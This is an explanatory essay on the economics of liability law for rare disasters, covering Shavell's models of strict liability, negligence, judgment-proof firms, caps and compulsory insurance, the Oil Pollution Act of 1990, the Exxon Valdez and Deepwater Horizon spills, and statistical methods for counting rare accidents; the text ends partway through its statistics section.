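# Does liability law prevent rare disasters? Evidence from oil and similar industries, and its bearing on AI

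## How liability is meant to prevent rare disasters

Liability law determines when a person or firm that causes harm must pay for it. Accidents mainly fall under tort law, which requires someone who wrongfully harms another person to pay them compensation, or "damages". If a tanker runs aground and ruins a fishery, the fishermen can claim damages from the shipowner even without a contract. Economists have been most interested in a side effect of this, which is that people and firms that expect to pay for accidents have a reason to prevent them.

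That reasoning is fairly easy to check for car crashes, because there are so many of them. It is harder to check for oil well blowouts, large tanker spills and chemical plant explosions, which are rare. A single one can also cost more than the responsible firm is worth. Legislators have nonetheless changed the liability rules for such industries, partly to reduce the number of disasters, and researchers have tried to find out whether the changes worked. Interpreting their results requires some idea of what liability should do in theory, and of when the theory gives no reason to expect an effect.

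### The rules and their names

Courts apply two main rules. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. A quarry whose blasting cracks a neighbour's wall pays for the wall even if the crew laid the charges well. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so a driver who keeps to the speed limit, watches the road and still hits a cyclist may owe nothing. Negligence is much more common. Legal systems keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives, according to *Liability for accidents* (2008), an encyclopaedia entry by Steven Shavell, a Harvard economist who worked out much of the theory in this field.

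Lawmakers often add a liability cap, a financial assurance requirement, or both. A liability cap is a legal upper limit on what an injurer must pay for one accident. If the cap is $1bn and a spill does $10bn of harm, the spiller pays $1bn and others bear the remaining $9bn. Financial assurance is a bond, insurance policy or other proof that money will be available for damages or clean-up. For example, a driller may have to lodge a bond with the state before starting a well. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA 90), which Congress passed after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill, uses both.

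### Why paying for harm should produce care

A firm deciding how much to spend on safety weighs the cost against what it stands to lose. If all the harm would fall on strangers who cannot sue, the firm has no financial reason to spend anything. If it must pay for the harm, it bears the expected cost of the risk it creates, which economists call internalising the harm. For example, a water company that must pay for every basement its burst mains flood has a reason to replace old pipes.

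*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives the example of an accident that would do harm of 100. With no care its probability is 15%, so the expected harm is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the probability to 10%, for a total cost of 13. High care costs 6 and cuts it to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is therefore best for society. In general, the best level of care *x* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *p* is the probability of an accident and *h* the harm. Under strict liability the injurer's expected cost equals this sum, so a firm that minimises its own costs chooses the socially best level of care without having to be told what it is.

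High care would prevent more accidents in this example, but it would be a waste because it costs 3 more and averts only 2 more in harm. The theory predicts that liability will minimize total cost rather than the number of accidents, so counting accidents alone can't show whether it has done so.

Negligence leads to the same level of care as strict liability if courts demand the right amount. A firm that takes moderate care spends 3 and owes nothing afterwards, while a firm that takes none expects to pay 15. But a court applying strict liability needs only to observe the harm, while a court applying negligence must also work out what care was worth taking and establish what care the firm took. Shavell points out that some behaviour, such as research and development, is hard to include in a negligence standard. A firm gains nothing under negligence from inventing a precaution that no court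 would have thought to require.

The case for liability rests mostly on deterrence, because ordinary insurance could compensate victims far more cheaply. Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits consume a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim.

### A $10bn accident and a $2bn firm

Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm runs one hazardous installation, such as an offshore well. Each year there is a 1% chance of an accident that would do $10bn of harm, so the expected harm is $100m a year. A precaution that costs $30m a year would halve the chance of an accident, cutting expected harm by $50m a year. The firm should take the precaution, because society would be $20m a year better off after paying for it.

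A precaution that costs $30m a year and cuts the annual chance of a $10bn accident by half a percentage point reduces expected damage by $50m a year. Under strict liability, a firm with at least $10bn in assets will take the precaution, because it would have to pay for all the damage. A firm with $2bn in assets would lose that $2bn and go bankrupt, leaving others to bear the remaining $8bn. The precaution reduces this firm's expected losses by only $10m a year, so the firm will not spend $30m on it.

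Such a firm is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay all the damages it may owe and so is only partly deterred by them. Even a rich firm is judgment-proof if the harm it might cause exceeds its assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the idea its standard mathematical treatment. His example was an electric utility with $100m in assets considering whether to build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars in damage. He also listed oil spills among the harms that could exhaust the assets of even a large enterprise.

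The firm would need at least $6bn in assets, because half a percent of them must come to at least $30m. Under a negligence rule that requires the precaution and excuses any firm that has taken it, $3bn is enough. A firm that skips the precaution then faces a 1% chance of losing everything it has, while a firm that takes it faces no liability, so 1% of assets, rather than half a percent, must reach $30m.

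| Firm's assets | Yearly saving from the precaution, strict liability | Yearly saving from the precaution, negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $5m | $10m |
| $2bn | $10m | $20m |
| $3bn | $15m | $30m (just enough) |
| $6bn | $30m (just enough) | $60m |
| $10bn | $50m | $100m |

The thresholds differ because spending $30m on the precaution only reduces the chance of having to pay damages under strict liability, but removes liability entirely under negligence. Under negligence, an injurer who has taken the precaution owes nothing even for the accidents that still happen, so their victims go uncompensated. Shavell proved the general result that injurers start to take proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability.

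Tougher law can therefore make a firm less safe. A firm with $4bn would take the precaution under negligence but drop it if the legislature switched to strict liability, doubling its chance of an accident. The choice of rule makes no difference for a firm with $2bn, which would skip the precaution even if that made it negligent.

This arithmetic assumes, as Shavell did, that care takes effort but does not use up the money available for damages. If care costs cash, the money a firm spends on safety is no longer there for victims to take, which makes care slightly cheaper for a firm that may go bankrupt. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, argued that strict liability can then produce more care than a negligence rule. For an accident this rare, the correction lowers the strict-liability threshold only from $6bn to about $5.97bn.

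A legal cap on liability weakens incentives in the same way as a shortage of assets. With a $1bn cap, the precaution saves the $2bn firm only $5m a year under strict liability, half of what it saved before. A company with $50bn also saves $5m, so the cap gives even the richest operator the same incentive as a firm that owns $1bn. Negligence does not solve the problem if the cap applies there too, because the precaution then saves only $10m a year, which is 1% of $1bn. Raising the cap strengthens a firm's incentive only until the cap equals the firm's assets. For the $2bn firm, raising it from $2bn to $10bn, or abolishing it, would change nothing.

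### Harms that nobody sues over

Deterrence also fails if the injurer is never sued. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) models the injurer's expected payment as the probability of an accident, times the probability of a suit, times the harm or the injurer's assets, whichever is smaller. Victims may not sue because they cannot trace the harm to its source, or because it is spread so widely that no one person has lost enough to make a suit worthwhile. Slow groundwater pollution is an example. A highly publicized blowout would draw suits, though some of the damage it does may be too hard to trace or too widely spread for victims to sue over.

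If the chance of being sued in the example is only 50%, even a company with unlimited assets saves just $25m a year under strict liability by taking the $30m precaution, so it skips it. Courts could correct this with Shavell's remedy, which is to double the damages in the cases that reach them because injurers pay only half the time. But this works only if the injurer has the money. With doubled damages, a firm needs assets of $12bn before the precaution pays, and the $2bn firm has no more reason to take it than before because it can't pay the higher damages.

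Older writing tended to treat injurers who cannot pay and injurers who are never caught as a single problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan proposed separating the two in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. The distinction is useful for rare disasters because the usual problem with a very large, very public accident is that the injurer cannot pay for all the harm.

Both problems get worse if the firm misjudges the risk. A wealthy company that believes its worst accident would cost $5bn, when it would actually cost $10bn, expects the precaution to save it only $25m and skips it in good faith. Liability influences a firm through what the firm believes about the risk, and a firm that has never had the accident has little evidence to correct those beliefs.

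### When compulsory insurance repairs the incentive

The $2bn firm will not voluntarily buy enough insurance to cover the damages it could not pay itself, because most of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. At a fair premium (one equal to the insurer's expected payout), full cover would cost $100m a year if the firm did not take the precaution. Without insurance, the firm's own expected loss is 1% of $2bn, or $20m a year.

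Suppose the law requires the firm to buy $10bn of cover. An insurer that checks for the precaution would charge a premium of $100m without it and $50m with it. The firm would then save $50m by spending $30m, the same incentive it would have if it could pay for all the damage itself. Less cover would also work, as long as the firm's own assets and its cover together reach the same $6bn as before. Since the firm has $2bn, it needs roughly $4bn of cover. If the law required only $1bn, the precaution would save the firm about $15m a year, which is less than it costs, so the firm would comply with the law and still not take the precaution.

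The premium also has to fall when the firm takes care. If the insurer charges $100m regardless, a fully insured firm gains nothing from the precaution. This is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss, as when a warehouse owner with full fire cover dismisses the night watchman. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found a less familiar form of it. If the law made our firm buy $4bn of cover at a flat premium of $40m, an accident would still bankrupt the firm and take everything it had left. But after paying the premium it would have only $1.96bn to lose, so the precaution would be worth $9.8m to it instead of $10m. Compulsory insurance would therefore slightly reduce the firm's incentive to take care.

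An insurer can easily verify that a plant has installed a safety device. It is much harder for it to tell how well a utility trains its reactor operators, an example Shavell gives. Whether real insurers watch closely enough is an empirical question, and the records of fuel tanks, ships and nuclear power offer some evidence.

Lawmakers could instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets before they may operate. This does not weaken anyone's incentive to take care, but a $6bn minimum would shut out the $2bn firm even if its well earned $200m a year, far more than the $80m combined cost of the precaution and the remaining expected harm. In Shavell's model, the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement whenever insurers can observe care. If they cannot, either may be better. Lawmakers could also extend liability to a richer party with some control over the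 firm, such as a parent company or a lender. This too works best when that party can see what the firm is doing.

### Liability or safety regulation

A regulator could instead order the firm to take the precaution. The firm's level of care would then no longer depend on its assets or the chance of a lawsuit. According to *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), the choice between regulation and liability depends on those two weaknesses of liability, the administrative costs of each approach, and whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk.

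Regulation's usual weakness is that regulators know less than firms about the risks at each site. Suppose the example also includes a second type of well, equally common, where the same accident would do only $4bn of harm. At these wells the precaution averts an expected $20m of harm a year but costs $30m. An inspector who cannot tell the two types apart must set one rule for both. Because the precaution averts $35m a year on average, the inspector should require it everywhere, which wastes $10m a year at each low-risk well. Strict liability would lead wealthy operators to take the precaution only at the high-risk wells, because each operator knows which type it has. But a regulator who has seen accidents across a whole industry may know of dangers that individual firms underestimate.

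Negligence law is also cheap to run. Shavell (2012) observed that regulators check compliance whether or not anything has gone wrong, while courts examine a firm's care only after harm has occurred. For an accident with a 1% chance of happening each year, that means annual inspections compared with about one trial a century. But the saving comes from having no court check the firm's precautions before the disaster.

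In Shavell's 1983 model, it is usually best to combine regulation with liability. The regulator sets a minimum standard somewhat lower than it would without liability, and the threat of liability leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. An exception important for rare disasters arises when firms' assets are small enough relative to the harm, or suits unlikely enough, that liability no longer moves any firm past the minimum. Regulation alone then does just as well. So in a closely regulated industry with thinly capitalised operators, a finding that liability has no effect on care may be what the theory predicts. In the 1983 working-paper version of his comparison of liability and regulation, Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should be directly constrained in important ways.

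### What a change in liability can alter

A new liability rule can change how much care firms take per unit of activity, such as the precautions at each well. Most of the argument so far has been about this effect, which is what people usually mean when they say liability makes an industry safer.

Liability can also change how much of the activity takes place. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that the two rules differ in this effect. Under negligence, a taxi driver who drives with due care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so fares do not include their cost, and people take too many taxis. Suppose a well earns $60m a year before any spending on safety or accidents. The precaution costs $30m and leaves $50m of expected harm, so the well's true cost is $80m and it ought to close. Under negligence, a firm with $10bn takes the precaution, owes nothing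 for the remaining harm, and keeps the well open. Under strict liability, it bears the full $80m and closes the well. Safety regulation has the same gap as negligence, since a firm that follows the rules does not pay for the harm that remains. Accidents can therefore fall after a legal change because firms drill less, even if each remaining well is as dangerous as before.

A change in the rules can also alter which firms carry out the activity. Under strict liability, the $2bn firm would run the same well without the precaution, at an expected cost to itself of $20m a year, and make $40m. The rich firm therefore has good reason to sell it the well, or to try to move the well into a subsidiary with few assets, rather than close it. If that happens, the switch from negligence to strict liability raises the yearly chance of an accident at that well from 0.5% to 1%. Compulsory insurance or a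 bond has the opposite effect, since a firm that cannot afford the cover has to leave the industry. If the firms that leave were the careless ones, the industry's accident rate falls even if the remaining firms change nothing.

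## Establishing what the law changed: the Oil Pollution Act of 1990

To find out whether a liability law reduced accidents, a researcher first has to establish what the law changed, for which firms, from what date, and what else changed at the same time. This is hard to do for OPA 90. Congress replaced a mix of older rules, so the size of the change depended on who spilled the oil and where. The act also forced shipowners to replace or rebuild most of their tankers.

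### What a spiller owed before 1990

The oldest of the rules was the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851, which limits what a shipowner owes after an accident to the value of the ship plus the freight due at the end of the voyage (National Research Council, *Oil in the Sea III*, 2003). Courts value the ship after the accident, so the limit falls as the damage to the ship increases, and an owner whose tanker has sunk may owe almost nothing. When the Torrey Canyon broke up off England in 1967 and spilled 37 million gallons, its owner asked a New York court to limit its liability to $50, the value of the one surviving lifeboat.

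Congress later added other statutes, which Lewis, in *It's Been 4380 Days and Counting Since EXXON VALDEZ*, divides into general pollution laws and laws for a single source, such as the Trans-Alaska pipeline or deepwater ports. Under the most important general law, the Clean Water Act, a tanker owner was strictly liable for the government's clean-up costs, but only up to $150 per gross ton. (A gross ton is a unit of a ship's enclosed volume, not its weight.) This limit applied unless the spill resulted from wilful negligence or misconduct that the owner knew about. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spills* (2023), the owner owed nothing for a spill more than 12 miles offshore unless the oil affected natural resources.

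A tougher statute covered oil loaded at the Alaskan port of Valdez, with strict liability up to $100m per spill. The shipowner paid the first $14m and an industry fund paid the rest. Operators of wells in federal waters had been strictly liable for damages up to $35m since 1978.

Many victims could recover nothing under any of these rules. Maritime law generally gave no compensation for lost income unless the claimant's own property was physically damaged, so a hotel that lost guests because of oil on the public beach next door had no claim.

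### The Exxon Valdez and its bill

On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground on Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The spill ranks only 35th by volume among tanker spills since 1967, but it hit a pristine American coast and television cameras covered it. Congress, which had argued about a single oil pollution law for more than a decade, passed one within 17 months, and President Bush signed it on August 18, 1990.

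Exxon's payments under the old law make the effect of the new one harder to measure. The Congressional Research Service puts the clean-up at about $2bn and natural resource damages at $1bn, in 1990 dollars. After litigation that reached the Supreme Court in 2008, Exxon also paid roughly $500m in punitive damages and another $500m in interest. The ship measured about 95,000 gross tons, so the Clean Water Act limit would have been about $14m. Exxon paid more than 200 times that because it ran much of the clean-up itself and faced state claims, criminal charges and private lawsuits that the federal limit did not cover.

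So the old cap was a poor guide to what a rich company would pay, and oil companies learned this in 1989, before Congress changed the law. The Congressional Research Service names both the cost of the Exxon Valdez spill and the threat of liability under OPA 90 as likely causes of the fall in spills during the 1990s, but offers no way to separate their effects. If a study only compares spills before and after 1990, its estimate of the statute's effect will include any reduction that came from shipowners seeing what Exxon paid.

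### The new liability rules

OPA 90 makes the owner or operator of a ship or facility strictly liable for oil spills in US navigable waters, on the adjoining shores, and at sea up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. The only defences are an act of God, an act of war, and the act or omission of certain third parties. The cargo owner is not liable unless it also owns or operates the ship.

The act also widened the damages a spiller owes. Besides clean-up costs, the spiller must pay for harm to natural resources, damaged property, lost subsistence fishing and hunting, lost profits and earnings, lost government revenue and the cost of extra public services. Natural resource damages can include "passive use", the value people place on a clean coast they never expect to visit. Officials may estimate this value with surveys that ask people what they would pay to preserve the place.

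The courts took some years to settle which losses the new damages covered. The National Research Council notes that in 1992 a federal court in Michigan dismissed claims for economic loss from claimants whose own property was not damaged, while most other courts read the act more broadly. A shipowner in 1991 therefore could not know exactly how much its liability had grown.

For ships, the limit is a sum per gross ton or a fixed minimum, whichever is greater. The table leaves out tankers of 3,000 gross tons or less, which have lower minimums.

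| Source of the spill | 1990 | 2006 | Set in 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hull tanker | $1,200 per ton or $10m | $3,000 per ton or $22m | $4,000 per ton or $29.6m |
| Double-hull tanker | $1,200 per ton or $10m | $1,900 per ton or $16m | $2,500 per ton or $21.5m |
| Other ships | $600 per ton or $500,000 | $950 per ton or $800,000 | $1,300 per ton or $1.1m |
| Offshore facility (damages only) | $75m | $75m | $167.8m |
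| Onshore facility | $350m | $350m | $725.7m |

The limits in the last column still apply in 2026, apart from any later inflation adjustments, which the act calls for at least every three years. The agencies have not always kept to that schedule. Nobody adjusted any of the limits for inflation until 2006, when Congress raised those for ships. The offshore cap stayed at $75m until the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2014), which oversees offshore leasing, raised it to $133.65m. That increase only made up for the rise in consumer prices since 1990, which had reduced the cap's real value by 44%.

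The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Oil Spill Financial Responsibility Adjustment of the Limit of Liability* brought the cap to its present level in 2023. Over the whole period, inflation adjustments multiplied the cap by 2.24. At that rate, the original tanker limit of $1,200 per ton would now be nearly $2,700, so the $2,500 limit for a double-hull tanker is slightly lower in real terms than the one Congress set in 1990. The Coast Guard's *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Limits* describes such increases as necessary to preserve the act's "deterrent effect". Since later increases have only roughly kept up with inflation, the 1990 increase is the only large, lasting rise in the federal liability of modern tankers.

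For a ship the size of the Exxon Valdez, the Oil Pollution Act raised the liability limit from about $14m under the Clean Water Act to $114m. The new limit would still have been less than 4% of the $3bn that Exxon owed for clean-up and damage to natural resources.

### How a spiller can lose the limit

A spiller loses the liability limit if it caused the spill through gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety, construction or operating rule. It also loses the limit if it fails to report the spill or refuses to cooperate with the clean-up. The breach-of-rules condition makes OPA 90 a mixture of the two liability rules from the previous section. Liability is strict up to the limit, but a firm pays more than that only if it did something wrong, and federal regulations define much of what counts as wrong.

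The well in the earlier example has a 1% yearly chance of a $10bn accident, and a precaution would halve that chance. Assume that all of the harm counts as damages, the original $75m offshore cap applies, and the operator can pay. If no regulation requires the precaution, and omitting it is not gross negligence, taking it cuts the operator's expected liability by 0.5% of $75m, or $375,000 a year. If a regulation does require it, half of the accidents at a well without it result from the breach, and the operator owes the full $10bn for those. The precaution then cuts expected liability by $50m a year, which equals the full reduction in expected harm. The liability rule therefore gives a wealthy firm a strong reason to obey safety regulations but a very weak one to go beyond them.

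### Certificates, the trust fund and the states

An owner whose only asset is the wrecked ship can't pay damages of $114m, even if the law makes it liable for that much. OPA 90 therefore requires ships to carry a certificate of financial responsibility, backed by insurance or other proof that the owner can pay up to its full limit. Offshore operators in federal waters must show that they can pay between $35m and $150m, depending on how much oil their worst spill would release. The top figure applies to any facility that could release more than 105,000 barrels.

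The act opened the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund to cover costs that the spiller does not. Congress had created the fund in 1986 but gave it no money or authority to spend until after the Exxon Valdez spill. Most of its money comes from a tax on oil, initially 5 cents a barrel and 9 cents from 2017. The fund gets money to fishermen and hotels quickly, but an importer pays the same tax on a barrel however safe the ship that carries it, so the tax, like a flat insurance premium, gives nobody a reason to take care.

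States can impose more liability than the federal act does. Alaska, California and Washington set no limit on liability, and claimants can seek punitive damages under state law, which OPA 90 does not provide. A spiller might therefore owe more than the federal limits in the table, depending on the state. States have much less freedom to regulate safety, because the Supreme Court decided in *United States v. Locke* (2000) that they may not set their own standards for matters such as tanker design and crew training.

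### The safety rules in the same act

OPA 90 changed liability, but it also contained many direct safety rules, which took effect over 25 years. The effect of liability is therefore hard to isolate by looking for a break in the accident record after August 1990.

| Date | What took effect |
|---|---|
| August 1990 | New liability rules for spills; double hulls for newly ordered tankers |
| 1993 | Ban on handling oil without a plan for a worst-case spill |
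| December 1994 | Certificates at the new, higher amounts for tankers |
| 1995 | First deadlines for older single-hull tankers to convert or leave US trade |
| January 2010 | Ban on most remaining single-hull tankers in US waters |
| 2015 | End of the last exceptions for single-hull tankers |

The act also required the Coast Guard to inspect spill-response equipment, have the hull plating measured on ships over 30 years old, and check the drug and alcohol records of mariners who apply for licences. It required tugs to escort single-hull tankers through Prince William Sound.

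Each of these rules could reduce spills even if shipowners ignored their liability for damages. A double hull keeps oil in the tank after some groundings, whatever the captain's incentives were. A response plan may reduce the amount of oil that reaches the shore, though it doesn't prevent groundings. The rules mostly applied to the same ships that faced the new liability, so no group of tankers faced the liability alone.

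The timing helps a little in separating the effect of liability from that of double hulls. Liability changed for everyone on one day, while shipowners replaced their hulls gradually, so double hulls could not explain much of a fall in spills in 1991 or 1992. Other rules, preparation for them, or the memory of Exxon's costs could still explain some of it. Even better data would not fully separate the effect of liability from that of the safety rules, because a spiller that breaks the rules loses its limit on liability, which is part of the reason to obey them. If a well-enforced hull inspection prevents a spill, the inspection and the fear of unlimited damages may both have been necessary.

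Comparing single-hull and double-hull tankers after the 2006 increases in liability limits does not isolate the effect of liability. Congress raised the limit to $3,000 a ton for single-hull tankers and only $1,900 for double-hull tankers, but the two groups also differ in hull design, which determines how much oil they spill, and by 2006 the single-hull ships were close to their phase-out deadline.

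### The offshore cap and what BP paid

OPA 90 treats oil wells differently from ships. An offshore operator must pay the whole cost of clean-up, and its liability is capped only for damage to natural resources and other people's livelihoods. For wells in federal waters, the original cap of $75m was almost unchanged in real terms from the $35m that Congress had set in 1978, because consumer prices had doubled in those twelve years.

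The Deepwater Horizon spill tested the law. On April 20, 2010, the rig exploded while working on BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people, and oil flowed from the well for almost three months. A federal court later found that 4 million barrels had left the reservoir and 3.19 million had entered the Gulf, with responders capturing the rest at the wellhead. The national commission on the spill put the economic losses at "tens of billions of dollars" (quoted in Viscusi and Zeckhauser 2011).

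BP did not invoke the cap. Within weeks it promised to pay all legitimate claims, and in June 2010 it agreed with the White House to put $20bn into an escrow account for them. Aldy, then a White House energy adviser, helped negotiate the account and the independent office that would handle claims. By 2018 BP had reported a total cost of about $65bn for the spill, including clean-up, compensation and penalties.

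BP had several self-interested reasons to pay. It held many other leases in the Gulf and needed the government's goodwill to work them. A court would probably not have applied the cap anyway, since a federal judge found in 2014 that BP had been grossly negligent. The cap also didn't cover penalties under the Clean Water Act, which could reach $4,300 per barrel for gross negligence, or $13.7bn for the oil that the court counted. BP settled those penalties for $5.5bn in 2015.

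A smaller operator could not have done the same. OPA 90 never required anyone to prove they could pay more than $150m, which is less than a quarter of one percent of BP's eventual cost. The $2bn firm in the previous section would have left most of the cost to the trust fund, the taxpayer and the victims. The House of Representatives voted in July 2010 to abolish the cap on damages, but the Senate never passed the bill, and the cap has since been adjusted only for inflation.

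This creates the same problem for researchers as the Exxon Valdez did. The statutory cap hardly changed in real terms between 1978 and 2023. But in the summer of 2010, large oil companies must have greatly changed their estimates of what they would pay for a blowout, even though the liability statute stayed the same.

### Did firms expect to pay more?

Lease auctions offer one way to estimate what firms expect to pay for spills. A company bidding for the right to drill a tract should offer at most the profit it expects from the oil, minus the spill damages it expects to owe. If it expects $100m in profit before spills and $20m in spill costs, it should bid no more than $80m. The Department of Energy's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Issues and Solutions* (1994), written while officials were planning the new insurance requirement for offshore operators, examined its likely effect on profits and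 lease bids for the same reason.

Opaluch and Grigalunas (1984), in *Controlling stochastic pollution events through liability rules*, had already applied this reasoning to a 1979 sale of leases on Georges Bank, a rich fishing ground off New England. They note that firms were by then strictly liable for oil spill damages in federal waters. They tested whether bids reflected the potential environmental costs, and estimated that firms' perception of environmental risk had lowered total winning bids by 20%. They concluded that liability rules have considerable potential for controlling accidental pollution.

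A discount of a fifth is large, and it suggests that oil companies expected to bear some of the cost of spills. But the estimate comes from one sale under one set of rules, so it cannot show that bids would have been higher under weaker liability. Companies may also have bid less for risky tracts because they expected delays, tighter regulation later on, or lawsuits from fishermen and environmental groups. Nor do lower bids show that companies took more precautions. If a firm expects to pay for spills no matter how carefully it drills, it will offer the government less for the lease and then drill the same way.

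The other study, Maniloff (2018), *An estimate of the producer cost of liability for oil spills*, looks at OPA 90 itself. It used the fact that the act imposed new liability on some oil and gas producers but not others. The timing also helped, since Congress was responding to a shipwreck, not to events in the oilfields. The data came from the State of Alaska's lease auctions between 1983 and 1999. If the new liability had cut firms' expected profits, bids from the affected producers should have dropped after 1990. Maniloff found no evidence of an economically substantial cost, and adding auctions after 1999 gave similar results. An earlier version, Maniloff (2013), in *Volatility and Uncertainty in Environmental Policy*, described the rule as having "very low compliance costs".

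Maniloff's result is consistent with the liability rule having reduced the risk of spills, because an effective precaution can be too inexpensive to have a visible effect on bids. Suppose, with invented figures, that a producer newly expects to owe $1m a year for spills, and that an alarm costing $50,000 a year would cut this to $100,000. If the producer buys the alarm, the new law costs it $150,000 a year, which would be hard to see in bids worth many millions, yet the risk has fallen by 90%. The result is equally consistent with producers having ignored the law. It does count against the idea that OPA 90 made them spend heavily on safety, because heavy spending would have reduced what they could afford to bid.

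The two findings also conflict less than they seem to. Opaluch and Grigalunas estimated the whole cost of environmental risk as bidders saw it, while Maniloff estimated only what one act added. That addition may have been small, because Alaska already held spillers strictly liable under its own law. If firms were already pricing in most of their liability by 1979, another federal statute in 1990 would have changed less. The locations also differed, and a blowout on a famous fishing ground threatens more people's income than one at a remote Alaskan lease.

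Neither study covers tankers, for which OPA 90 changed much more. Jin and Kite-Powell (1999) cite figures putting independent foreign tankers' share of US oil imports at 70%, and note that a single large spill in a sensitive area could do billions of dollars in damage. Many of those tankers belonged to companies that owned little else. The 1851 act had protected such companies almost completely once the ship was lost. Shipping firms and their insurers behaved as if they expected to pay more under the new law. Shell announced in 1990 that it would stop sending its own tankers to US ports, except for an offshore terminal in Louisiana, and the mutual insurers that covered most of the world's fleet refused to provide the guarantees for the new certificates.

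## Counting rare accidents and knowing how many are enough

Even if firms expect a law to cost them money, it may not prevent accidents, so researchers also have to count accidents before and after it. For disasters, the counts are very small. Oil platforms in US federal waters had two spills of 1,000 barrels or more between 1974 and 2000 and two more between 2001 and 2015, according to ABS Consulting's *2016 Update of Occurrence Rates for Offshore Oil Spills* (2016), which the offshore regulators commissioned. Four spills are too few to show whether platforms had become safer.

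### What to count, and per what

A study can measure the number of accidents, the volume spilled, the number of deaths or the cost. Cost seems closest to what society cares about, but it depends partly on the law under study. OPA 90 allowed claims for lost earnings that earlier law had barred, so the same spill could have a higher recorded cost in 1995 than in 1985. Deaths are hard to conceal, but many large spills kill nobody. Total volume depends too much on a few huge spills. Counting accidents above a fixed size is usually the best choice, even though it treats a spill of 1,000 barrels the same as one of 4 million.

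A count also needs a measure of exposure, which is the amount of activity that could produce an accident, such as barrels shipped or rigs drilling. If spills halve because companies ship half as much oil, each voyage is as dangerous as before. For the platforms, the result depends heavily on the measure. Each platform produced more oil in the later period, so the same four spills amount to a rise of roughly a quarter per barrel produced, but about 70% per year of platform operation (a platform-year). Neither measure is clearly right. Counting platform-years gives a deepwater complex with a dozen wells the same weight as a small platform with one, while counting barrels makes little sense for hurricane damage, since a storm threatens every structure in its path. ABS Consulting therefore also tried combining them, using platform-years for hurricane spills and barrels for the rest.

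Dividing the number of accidents by exposure also hides any accidents that a liability law prevents by leading firms to close wells. A study needs the raw count to detect this effect and the accident rate to detect changes in care.

### When reporting changes and safety does not

Government records of offshore pipeline spills include only those of at least 50 barrels before 1971, and those of one barrel or more from then on. The recorded total rose from 15 in 1964–1970 to 97 in 1971–1975, but the number of spills of 1,000 barrels or more was three in each period. Counting only spills large enough to be recorded under both rules avoids mistaking the change in recording for a decline in safety.

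A law meant to improve safety can cause the same problem by requiring firms to report more. Türkiye's 2012 safety law widened employers' duty to report injuries. Ekimci Deniz, Töreyin and Akgün (2026), in *Asymmetric impact of the 2012 Occupational Health and Safety Law*, estimate that it immediately raised reported injuries by 584 per 100,000 insured workers, compared with a rate of 627 in 2012. Between 2007 and 2024, the number of reported injuries rose ninefold. Deaths at work rose 82% while the insured workforce doubled, so the death rate fell by about 9%. Work probably didn't become several times more dangerous while the death rate fell, so much of the rise in reported injuries probably came from fuller reporting.

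Liability can encourage spillers to report accurately or to underreport. OPA 90 encourages reporting by removing the liability limit for a spiller that fails to report. But the spiller generally estimates the volume on which its fine depends, according to *Dirty Drilling*, a report by the campaign group Oceana. A higher fine per barrel therefore gives the spiller a reason to estimate low. Insurance claims are no more reliable as a measure of accidents. *Characterising the Burden of Work-Related Injuries in South Australia* lists tighter eligibility for benefits among the possible reasons why claims there fell.

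One way to check firms' reports is to compare them with records that someone else keeps. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) matched Michigan employers' reports of serious injuries to the records of the state's 134 hospitals.

### A model for counts

If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is *μ*, the probability of exactly *k* accidents is *e*^(−*μ*) *μ*^*k* / *k*!. The variance equals the mean, so chance alone produces large swings. Even if safety doesn't change, an industry that averages 5 accidents a year will have two or fewer in about one year out of eight, and eight or more about as often.

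To estimate the effect of a law, researchers usually fit a regression of this form:

log(expected accidents) = log(exposure) + *a* + *b* × law

Here "law" is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The log(exposure) term is an offset, which means the model fixes its coefficient at 1, so doubling the amount of shipping doubles the expected number of accidents. The rate ratio is *e*^*b*, and a ratio of 0.7 means 30% fewer accidents per unit of exposure. Researchers can add terms for other changes, such as hull design, or for a group that the law did not affect.

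Real accidents violate the Poisson model's assumptions in two ways. First, one storm can cause several spills. Hurricane Rita destroyed a platform and two drilling rigs in 2005. Counted separately, those three spills and Deepwater Horizon would make four large platform spills in 2001–2015, but ABS Consulting counts two because it treats the hurricane as a single event to keep the events independent. Second, accident rates differ between firms and years for reasons the researcher can't observe, which makes the counts vary more than the Poisson model allows.

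The usual remedy is the negative binomial model, which sets the variance at *μ* + *αμ*², where *μ* is the mean, and estimates *α* from the data. With a mean of 5 and an *α* of 0.2, the variance is 10, while the Poisson model assumes it is 5. A researcher who used the Poisson model on such data would find a "significant" effect for about one in six ineffective laws, instead of the intended one in twenty.

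### How many accidents a study needs

Suppose an industry has 5 accidents a year and a new law really does cut them by 30%. A researcher has ten years of data before the law and ten after, with constant exposure, so the expected counts are 50 and 35. The uncertainty in the result comes from a short formula, where *A* is the number of accidents before and *B* the number after:

standard error of the log rate ratio = √(1/*A* + 1/*B*)

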